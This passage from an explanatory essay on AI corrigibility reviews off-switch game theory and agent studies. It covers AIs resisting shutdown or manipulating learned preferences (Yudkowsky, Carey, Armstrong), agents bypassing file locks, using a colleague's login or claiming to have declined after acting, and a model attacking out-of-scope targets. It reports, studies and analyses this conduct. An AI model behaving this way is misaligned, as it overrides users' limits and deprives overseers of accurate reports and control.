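Questions also take up the person's time. If asking has any downside for her, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a perfectly rational person, and an uncertain robot may not either. Suppose each question sets the manager back half a point. Even if she never errs, the assistant should ask at 90% confidence, where asking gains 2 points, but not at 99%, where it gains 0.2. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. That would preserve the incentive to defer, but the assistant would then ignore the time its questions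 take and might ask far too often.

Another difficulty is that the manager may have no settled preference. Suppose naming the clinic gains 4 points in clients' understanding and loses 5 points in privacy. She gives understanding a weight of 55% on average, but the weight varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the assistant makes her choose, she will name the clinic about 46% of the time. An assistant that assumes one fixed trade-off will mistake this variation for carelessness.

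In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that forcing a rational person to choose between two options can make her look error-prone. A robot with no uncertainty will then avoid her supervision. They propose letting her answer that neither option is better. The robot then learns several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if it does better across all of them.

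With this change, no alternative beats deferring to a rational person. But the robot may find deferring and acting incomparable, and it would then need another rule to choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often in practice, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one.

### Misleading answers and unwelcome information

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that these models can't guarantee that AI agents will always defer. In his example, a robot called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer won't reflect what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking.

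Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself. Benavoli and colleagues proved that in their game the person does best by being honest, except when she can foresee her own mistake, but real people don't always do what is best for them. For any rate of misleading answers above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough to stop asking.

Rob could also listen to Alice and then decide for itself. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses, so Rob has no reason to avoid listening. But if 2% of answers are misleading, Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says. Neth concludes that a robot can value learning about someone's preferences without being willing to defer to that person.

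Even the reason to listen depends on Good's conditions, which require the agent to maximise average utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a sensible agent would allow for some chance that its own updating will go wrong. Neth points out that this doubt can make it rational to refuse free information.

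Some forms of caution, such as the worst-case rules that keep a system away from unfamiliar plans, can also remove its reason to consult anyone. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes also gives extra weight to the chance that new evidence will mislead it. Suppose the assistant judges each option by its worst case. Leaving the clinic out scores 0. Asking scores −20, since the manager might approve by mistake, so the assistant leaves the clinic out without asking. This protects her privacy, but the assistant never learns what she wants.

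Good's theorem also assumes that learning changes only the agent's beliefs. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. Such an agent may manipulate what it learns, refuse to learn, or choose an action that is worse than another under every relevant reward function. For example, the assistant might earn 10 points if the manager favours openness but only 3 if she favours privacy. If it is scored by whichever reward function it ends up learning, it has a reason to ask a leading question such as "You don't mind me being open with clients, do you?"

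Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. It is "uninfluenceable" if the agent learns its reward function by discovering facts about the world. The assistant would then try to find out what the manager already thought about privacy instead of trying to change her answer.

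Neth argues that misleading answers are common enough that nobody should assume failures to defer are rare, and that a single irreversible action could cause a catastrophe. He doesn't show how often real systems would fail to defer. His most damaging point is about the game's purpose, which was to help designers build robots that would defer even if nobody could write down the right reward function. If a robot's deference depends on its prior over human preferences, designers have to get that prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

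### Errors in the robot's own model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when designers give a robot mistaken beliefs about rewards. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original assistance-game model.) In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe option that earns 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to earn 2 or −50. A person knows what the risky option will earn and tells the robot what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot believes the risky option earns either 2 or 54.

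A robot with this error rates the risky option as best in both cases. If the person tells it to stop, it can only interpret the order as one of her occasional mistakes. It therefore causes the 50-point loss in 5% of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no game can earn more than 2 points, no instructions from her could make the average positive. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot has no more reason to obey a shutdown order than any other.

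Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The person asks for the safe option and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores her. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the shutdown switch works if it can.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a robot that is working properly shuts down and achieves nothing. A subtler method, utility indifference, sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. In the simple version that Carey tests, the result depends on trivial details. The robot leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would bring a slight net loss, but avoids shutdown if it could gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

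Checks on the model can also fail for the same reason as the model itself. Suppose the assistant can't distinguish a reply sent to one client from a reply copied to a whole team. It would score all its predictions of the manager's choices as correct, so it could pass a test of those predictions, start acting alone and copy in the team every time.

The 10% chance of a sign error is invented, and careful testing might well catch an error that crude. But Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. An assistant whose hypotheses leave out privacy would also see no good reason for the manager's refusal, and might treat it as a mistake.

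### When the system expects to finish learning

The reason to defer can disappear even if everything works as the designers intended. Suppose the manager errs 5% of the time and the assistant starts out 90% confident that she is happy for clients to know about the clinic. It asks, because 5% is below the limit of 18%, and she approves. She is 19 times as likely to approve if she is happy as if she minds, so the assistant's confidence rises to 99.4%. The limit falls to 1.2%, which is below her error rate, so the assistant doesn't ask the next time the question comes up.

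If an AI is right about what a person values, she loses nothing when it stops deferring to her. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky argues that the prospect of learning what people value can give an AI a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

He considers an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one and finds them equally likely. No plan does very well under more than one of them. If the AI optimises any one function, it scores 10 under that function and 0 under the other two. People know which function is true, but they are less capable and would score only 7 by themselves. The AI compares its options using its own estimates.

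| Option | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pick one function and optimise it now | 3.3 |
| Follow a plan that compromises between all three | 5 |
| Accept shutdown and leave matters to people | 7 |
| Stay on, learn from people which function is true, then optimise it | Just under 10 |

Without the last option, the AI's uncertainty would lead it to welcome shutdown, as in the off-switch game. When that option is available, it prefers to study people and prevent them from switching it off. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it already expects that staying on will let it do better later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned a version of this problem, in which a robot that has other ways to learn about a person's preferences may disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

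Designers might try to remove the last option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the true function from human behaviour. But people score 7 only because they act on the true function, which tends to reveal it. If they instead did something fairly good under all three functions, the AI could probably find a plan that was better under all three. Either way, it would have little reason to defer to them.

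Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't give the AI a lasting reason to defer either. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had a single fixed utility function.

This would be harmless if one of the three functions were correct. But suppose people want something not on the list, and the AI's final plan would score −50 by their standards. When they reach for the switch, the AI treats this as evidence about which of its three functions is true. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It would have good reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to listen to their objections to paperclips.

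Yudkowsky thinks a solution would require an AI that could doubt its own final conclusions. When people tried to switch it off, it would have to infer that its view of their values would still be wrong even after it had fully accounted for their behaviour. Such an AI is hard to build, because an ordinary reasoner that expected its conclusion to be wrong in a particular way would correct it.

### How much the argument shows

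Ivan Vendrov, defending utility uncertainty, replies that this argument combines two problems that should be kept separate. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI assigns zero probability to the true utility function. Any supporter of the approach would agree that this is a bad prior, so Vendrov assumes that the true function is one of the three. If the AI then correctly judges that shutdown would be worse for people, its refusal serves their values. If it judges incorrectly, that is a mistake more capable AIs should make less often.

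Competition might leave even capable AIs with false beliefs. Developers may select systems for their ability to get things done, and a system that works to keep its beliefs accurate may lose to one that doesn't. Vendrov concludes that the problem of fully updated deference is a mixture of bad priors and the competitive disadvantage of keeping beliefs accurate. He doesn't claim that this makes utility uncertainty a promising approach overall.

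His reply counts against the claim that uncertainty would fail even with a good prior, but it gives little reassurance about a partially aligned system, whose hypotheses may well leave something out. Greater capability won't correct that omission. If the assistant that had never considered privacy were more capable, it would only become certain sooner that the manager wanted speed.

People might object to an AI that refused to be overruled, even if the AI had a good prior, because they might value control for its own sake. Vendrov's argument can allow for this only if the AI includes that preference among its hypotheses and gives it enough weight.

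Christiano accepts much of Vendrov's analysis but thinks the argument still matters. Many researchers want corrigibility because it could make an AI safe even if nobody had solved the problem of learning human values. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility can't achieve this by itself. Once the AI has taken in all the evidence, its behaviour depends on whether its learning procedure leads to the right values. Christiano's work on the easy goal inference problem gives reasons to think that such a procedure is hard to find even with unlimited data.

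He doesn't think every failure of this kind would be extreme. He considers it very unlikely that realistic uncertainty about human values would lead an AI to kill everyone, because it is fairly obvious that people don't want that. The danger is greater for values that are less obvious or that people rarely express.

Christiano also reports a conversation with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the original off-switch paper. As Christiano understands him, Russell accepts that the problem may be hard in the limit but hopes that cognitive science can keep up with progress in AI. Designers would then always have a model of people good enough for the systems they were building.

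Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work briefly, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. Vendrov also thinks a good enough solution would be valuable, because it would provide more time. Hong and Bhatia found that better models of people usually lead to better inferences, which gives the hope some support. But someone would still have to judge whether the current model was good enough for the next system.

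Rohin Shah doesn't find the fully updated deference objection very compelling, but he doubts utility uncertainty because he thinks it moves all the complexity of alignment into other parts of the design. Vendrov largely agrees. For the calendar assistant, those parts would include the list of hypotheses about what the manager values and the assumptions that link her behaviour to those values. If both were right, the assistant might do what she wanted even if it didn't stay willing to defer, but if either were wrong, its uncertainty might not protect her.

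### Deference as an aim in itself

Designers could instead try to give the system a preference for deferring for its own sake. Christiano distinguishes this kind of corrigibility from the kind that emerges from uncertainty about rewards. An assistant with this preference would let the manager overrule it even if it were certain she was wrong, so learning more would not automatically remove its reason to defer.

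Designing such a preference is difficult. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they lose something by doing so. An agent that can distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer either that the button is pressed or that it stays unpressed, which gives it a reason to influence what people do with it.

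*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes making the preference depend on the instruction. The assistant earns a bonus for shutting down if the manager tells it to, and the same bonus for staying on if she doesn't. If the bonus were 100 points, the assistant would still disobey when disobeying was worth 101. To rule this out, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon give obedience lexical priority, so the assistant compares plans by obedience first and uses the value of the task only to break ties. These preferences are "non-Archimedean" because no amount of success at the task can add up to the value of obeying.

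Under lexical priority, even a very large reward gives the assistant no reason to disobey, but the rule causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan gives a 99.9999% chance that the assistant will obey a future shutdown order, and another gives 99.9998%. If the assistant applies the rule to these probabilities, it must choose the first plan, however much better the second is for the manager. It might then spend all its time protecting its own off switch. The designers would need to decide which differences in probability are too small to count.

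The rule also governs only how the assistant responds to an instruction. If the assistant could obey either instruction perfectly, the value of the task determines which one it prefers, and it may prefer to stay on and finish its work. It could then have a reason to talk the manager out of ordering a shutdown. To prevent this, the designers would need something like the safeguards that Armstrong and colleagues define for learning a reward function, so that the assistant couldn't gain by influencing the manager's choice of instruction.

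Carey prefers to rely on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify rigorously, that can override everything else. Even if the system's reward function and prior are wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and should have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but he doesn't provide a design.

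A system might instead learn from people to value deference, as it learns their other preferences. Christiano thinks it plausible that "narrow" value learning, which tries to learn a limited set of preferences instead of everything people care about, could work well enough to teach a system corrigibility. In that case, fully updated deference might not be a serious problem. But he isn't convinced that uncertainty about rewards would be the main reason such a system was corrigible.

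Deference is probably easier to learn than everything the manager values. She may correct the assistant several times a day, whereas a question about her illness might arise once in two years. The assistant would still have to learn whose corrections count and what to do if she hurriedly gives an order she would soon regret.

The assistant would also have to learn how long she wants to have the final say. She may want it permanently, or only until the assistant has become reliable. Both possibilities fit every correction she made while it was still unreliable, so the assistant can't learn from those corrections whether to keep deferring once it is confident that it knows what she wants.

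## Whether today's language models and agents know when to stop and ask

An assistant that tells a client about the oncology clinic may not have noticed that the message raised a question about the manager's wishes, or it may have noticed and sent the message anyway. The harm to her privacy is the same either way, but making the assistant better at detecting the limits of its understanding would help only in the first case.

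A test that records only what a system did can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers can learn more by asking the model whether an instruction is ambiguous, checking whether it received a warning before it acted, reading the reasoning it wrote, or stating the limit explicitly to see whether the behaviour stops.

### Questions a model could have asked

The simplest tests give a language model a question that has no answer, or more than one. AbstentionBench (2025) contains about 35,000 unanswerable questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results as showing that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solves the problem of models answering when they should abstain.

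*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could detect ambiguous questions to some extent when asked to judge them, but rarely requested clarification when asked to answer the same questions. They requested it even less often when given retrieved documents along with the question, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The effect of the documents is discouraging for the calendar assistant, which always works from two years of records.

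In these results, models appear to recognise a limit and ignore it, but asking "Is this ambiguous?" may lead a model to consider something it would not otherwise have considered. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it registers the ambiguity while answering.

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a question lacks necessary information. If the probe succeeds, the model's activity distinguishes such questions from others, even when its answers show no sign of this. The model may not use this signal, so the researchers also altered the activity of the relevant neurons to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

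A probe, like the detector trained on labelled corrections, can learn only from gaps that people have already recognised. It would probably miss the request to meet on Thursday afternoon, because the request's wording is unambiguous.

### Instructions that leave out the target

A chatbot that should have asked a question gives a wrong answer, but an agent can also run commands, edit files or send messages, so it may do something it cannot undo. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how coding agents handle vague instructions for routine work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service.

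The study used 69 tasks, each with one correct action, and varied the wording of each instruction in 32 ways. Some versions were vague about the operation, and others were vague about the target, asking for "the old one" when several objects fitted. Half the versions placed the work on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and could not be reversed. Everything else about the task stayed the same. A fixed program compared the system before and after each run, and counted an action as correct only if the agent changed what the user intended and nothing more.

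The table gives combined results for five pairings of a model with agent software, at the lowest and highest level of each kind of change.

| What varied in the instruction | How often agents acted | Share of those actions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, from clear to vague | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Target, from unique to ambiguous | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Possible damage, from contained to widespread | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

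When the target was most ambiguous, the agents still acted in well over half of runs, and more than nine in ten of those actions were wrong in some way. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object based on its surroundings instead of checking which one the user meant.

The last row is the most troubling for the idea of a cautious system. In the off-switch game, the value of asking is the expected harm that a human's refusal would prevent, so a system should ask more often as the potential harm grows. But these agents were almost as willing to act when a mistake could spread through a production system as when it would stay contained.

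The agents did sometimes ask. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, asked in 44.5% of runs with the company's Claude Code software and 38.3% with OpenCode, which can run models from different companies. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The agents asked more often as the target became more ambiguous, but not consistently more often as the operation became vaguer. With Claude Code, Haiku asked in 63.1% of runs at the third of four levels of vagueness about the operation and 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is ambiguous, such as which of three branches to delete, but nothing specific to ask about when the request is very vague.

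If they are right, agents may be worst at asking about the gaps that matter most for partial alignment. An assistant that has never considered privacy has no list of options to offer the manager. It would need to ask something like "Is there any reason not to say why you are busy?", but nothing in the request would prompt that question.

Asking more questions also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software but only 10.5% with OpenCode, perhaps because Codex has a built-in tool for asking. Yet the agent exceeded its instructions about equally often, in 32.6% of runs with Codex and 32.2% with OpenCode, and it got fewer runs right with Codex (15.5% against 25.3%). Many of the extra questions seem to have come in runs where the agent would otherwise have acted correctly or held back anyway.

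Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models as agents in simulated systems, with confirmation prompts turned off. A person's working environment would also contain more clues about the intended target. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often accidents happen in practice. They are better evidence of what changes an agent's behaviour, because only the instruction varied, but they can't show why possible damage made so little difference. The instruction contained the cue, but the agents may not have connected it with a need for caution.

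### Warnings that appear during the work

Liu and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of failure. They tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with one of them. In one pair, a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but in one version the rebooking instructions contradict each other. To pass the pair, a model must complete the acceptable task and explicitly refuse the other or ask for clarification.

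A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, statistically tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. The average pass rate ranged from 28% when sources of information conflicted to 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. A missing tool blocks the agent, whereas an agent with conflicting sources can still finish the task by picking one.

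A model might stop too rarely because it can't tell the two tasks in a pair apart, or because it can but leans towards acting. Liu and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate these. Let h be the share of tasks on which a model stops when it should, and f the share on which it stops when it should not. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes better between the tasks, and a higher c means that it leans more towards acting. Working backwards from the published values of d′ and c gives the approximate rates in this table.

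| Model | Stops when it should | Stops when it should not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 6% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 19% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 13% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 8% | 1.32 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are about equally good at telling tasks they should stop on from tasks they should complete, but Opus stops more often on both kinds. DeepSeek's newer model stops less often on both kinds than its older one, while its ability to tell them apart (d′) is almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that training which rewards action would produce this pattern. A developer could presumably make a model stop more often, but it would then refuse more of the tasks it should complete.

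In ordinary work, most stops would be false alarms, as with the detector of unfamiliar messages. If two of the calendar assistant's 1,000 messages raise a question of privacy, an assistant with Opus's rates would stop for one or two of those and about 190 of the other 998. With GPT-5.5's rates, it would stop for about 87 of the 998. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the acceptable tasks in the test closely resemble unacceptable ones and most scheduling messages don't.

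How often a model stops depends on its agent software as well as its training. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus from Anthropic's agent software to an alternative, OpenClaw, it passed 92.2% of the tasks where it should have stopped, up from 79.0%. But it passed fewer of the tasks it should have completed, 69.5%, down from 76.1%.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only when the agent uses a tool, such as a search that returns two conflicting records. Liu and colleagues located where the warning appeared in 1,637 such runs. The agent succeeded in 62.6% of them. In 74% of the failures, the warning had appeared but the agent continued. In 23%, the agent never came across the warning, and in 3%, it acted too early to have seen it.

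They conclude that most of the failures come from agents not complying with the warning rather than being unaware of it. The data don't fully support this, because the logs show only that the information reached the model, not that the model recognised it as a reason to stop. An assistant that reads "oncology clinic, 2 p.m." in the calendar and passes it on to a client would count as having seen the warning, even if it had no idea that illness can be private. The 74% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these failures in which the agent understood the warning and disregarded it.

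In one of the clearer runs, GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. In 115 of the runs where stopping was correct (2.6%), agents went ahead and then told the user that they had declined. If the calendar assistant did this, the manager would believe that the client didn't know about her illness and would have no reason to correct the assistant.

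The 23% need a different remedy, because an agent that never finds the warning needs to look harder before it acts. Models varied greatly in how often this happened. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached the warning in 19.6% of these runs, compared with 1.0% for Opus 4.7.

As in the study by Ji and colleagues, the stakes made little difference to whether models stopped. When stopping was the right response, models refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that would have changed something and 62.0% of tasks that only called for a report.

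### Limits that nobody wrote down

An agent can also do more than the user authorised while carrying out a task it is right to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent overeager if it does this on a harmless task that it could have finished without exceeding its authority. In one example, researchers gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file.

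It is difficult to measure whether agents know when to stop and ask, because a test that tells the agent what it may touch removes the need to work that out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports the results of a study that ran about 7,500 trials across 500 scenarios. Claude Code never took an unrequested action when the prompt stated what was authorised, but it did so in 17.1% of trials without that statement.

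The zero shows that Claude Code follows a limit when someone writes it down, so the 17.1% looks more like a failure to see the limit than a decision to ignore it. Written limits help users who can list what they want left alone, but they do not help the manager, who never wrote a rule about her illness.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, first tested agents without a written limit, then with one. They wanted the tests to be realistic because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so they cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. Another model then played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges, steering each session towards a temptation. A judging model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. In 900 sessions, no agent stated outright that it was being tested,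 though five raised the possibility.

The table gives the range across three models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Situation | What counted as overstepping | Sessions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions about the code | Changing any file | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
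| The task requires editing a file that is locked | Getting around the lock | 87 to 94 |

In some sessions, the agent never came across the colleague's login, so the rate might be higher if every agent had found it. The highest figure for questions, 31 for Kimi K3, may include harmless edits to comments or notes. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that switching to a colleague's account "might be risky", then switched anyway.

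The rate for locked files is very high, but a lock can be a mistake, and an agent that removes one may believe it is fixing a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those 100 sessions with a written project rule that nobody should edit read-only files or change their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions.

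This suggests that Terra and DeepSeek were not originally acting out of defiance, but they had not simply overlooked the restrictions either. In one session without the rule, Terra found a flag that someone had set to prevent changes to the file. It removed the flag, made its edit and never mentioned this to the user. Terra treated the flag as an obstacle to the task, not as a sign of what somebody wanted.

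A third kind of failure, between missing a limit and disregarding it, is to notice the limit but misunderstand it. A partially aligned system seems especially prone to this. If a manager marked an appointment as private in her calendar, an assistant could read the mark correctly and still not understand that she would mind a client hearing about the appointment. It might treat the mark as a display setting that makes the reason for the appointment harder to copy into an email.

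Kimi K3's 13 sessions are better evidence of disregard for the rule. In one, it described the written rule as a hard constraint and then wrote, "I need to work around it." In another, it tried to unlock the file by reflex, then reread the rule and put its changes elsewhere, which looks more like carelessness. But the written rule prevented at least 85% of the bypasses that Kimi K3 would otherwise have made, so even this model mostly obeyed a limit once someone had stated it. Moonshot had reported that Kimi K3 was excessively proactive, and speculated that training on long tasks was responsible.

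### Questions and interruptions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, rather than experiments in situations chosen by researchers. It compared how often the agent stopped to ask with how often people interrupted it.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, by more than two to one on the most complex tasks, according to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted.

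| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing logins or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
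| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features could affect the numbers.

The study counts the questions Claude Code asked but not those it should have asked, which is a larger problem for judging safety. An agent that asked about every choice of method and never about privacy would look attentive by this measure. Only about a third of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a request, get access or seek approval. In the largest group, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which means it had already identified the options.

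The interruptions give some indirect evidence that Claude Code doesn't always ask when it could. Nearly a third of them supplied context or corrections that it lacked, and it presumably could have asked for at least some of these. But people can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and they check fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. They seem to be replacing approval with monitoring, which works well for mistakes they can reverse.

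Human approval of each action may be a weak check. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Users surely think about some of those requests before approving them, but the figure is consistent with the worry that people who get many requests stop reading them.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimates that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

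Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and encourages other developers to do the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 often asked questions in the experiments by Ji and colleagues, which is consistent with this training, but comparing different companies' models can't isolate its effect. To measure that, a developer would have to compare versions of the same model with and without the training, and count both the mistakes it prevented and the needless questions it added.

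### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex. One reason it gave was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model also fell short in how it told users about its work.

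In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It did not always report accurately what it had and had not done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model was involved in an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

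Remedies that depend on people work less well when the assistant's reports are inaccurate. The manager can correct an assistant that tells her it has overstepped, but if it leaves this out, she may conclude from its record that she can safely give it more freedom.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra don't settle whether it failed to recognise its limits. The evidence is clearer for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set of runs.

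In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked unlisted targets even though its instructions explicitly put anything not listed out of bounds. In its reasoning, it sometimes identified an action as out of scope and then gave reasons for doing it, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. This is very direct evidence of disregard. AISI noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. If it thought the targets were not real, it may have judged that the limit didn't matter, so although it still broke its instructions, the runs are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target.

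According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

Signal detection theory suggests that a model that only became worse at recognising limits would tend both to overstep and to stop needlessly more often. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, but it stopped short less often than its predecessor, which looks more like the shift towards acting that Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek's models. It may have recognised its limits about as well as its predecessor but needed a stronger reason to stop. However, laziness includes giving up on work that is merely hard, so less laziness doesn't show how the model treated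 limits. OpenAI could test this with paired tasks that differ only in whether the user has authorised the next step.

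## Whether caution can be defined without knowing human values

In a test with paired tasks, researchers decide in advance which action oversteps, but a system working alone has to decide for itself. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong argued that a system can't do this reliably without knowing a great deal about what people value. Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah, who also work on AI safety, thought it would need to know much less. They debated this mostly in comments on Armstrong's forum posts.

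### What makes an effect large or dangerous

Armstrong was arguing against a two-stage plan, in which researchers first learn how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely and add human values afterwards. Yudkowsky had described a test for the first stage, in which the AI must put two strawberries on a plate without killing everyone as a side effect. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules. An AI that passed would be extremely capable, and would have done the task as intended while leaving the rest of the world alone.

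Armstrong replies that a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world. It will order materials, people will react to the news that it exists, and even its small movements will eventually alter the weather. Its designers can only ask that its effects not be large or dangerous, and he argues that what counts as large or dangerous depends on human values. For example, the AI might work out that it has unbalanced the Earth very slightly, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If it measures effects by the mass they displace, killing everyone would count as a trivial side effect of correcting the orbits, because everyone alive weighs perhaps 400 million tonnes in total, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

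The AI would also have to judge situations unlike any it had learned from, if only to avoid them, and its concepts might fail there. On AXRP, Armstrong compared this to what happened after physicists abandoned the ether and had to fit their old results into a new framework.

One commenter doubted that people are indifferent even to chaotic changes in the weather. We leave the weather to luck because we can't control it, but if we could steer a hurricane away from a city, we would care very much. Armstrong answered that we would hardly mind if the same weather came six days early. The objection strengthens his case, because an AI has to judge every effect it learns to foresee.

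Another commenter suggested that it may be easier to recognise a morally neutral effect than an improvement. Armstrong replied that a neutral act can contain gains and losses that cancel out, so the AI must be able to weigh both. That is true of acts with trade-offs, but a cautious AI could refuse those and do only things nobody would object to. Byrnes thinks this would leave it plenty to do.

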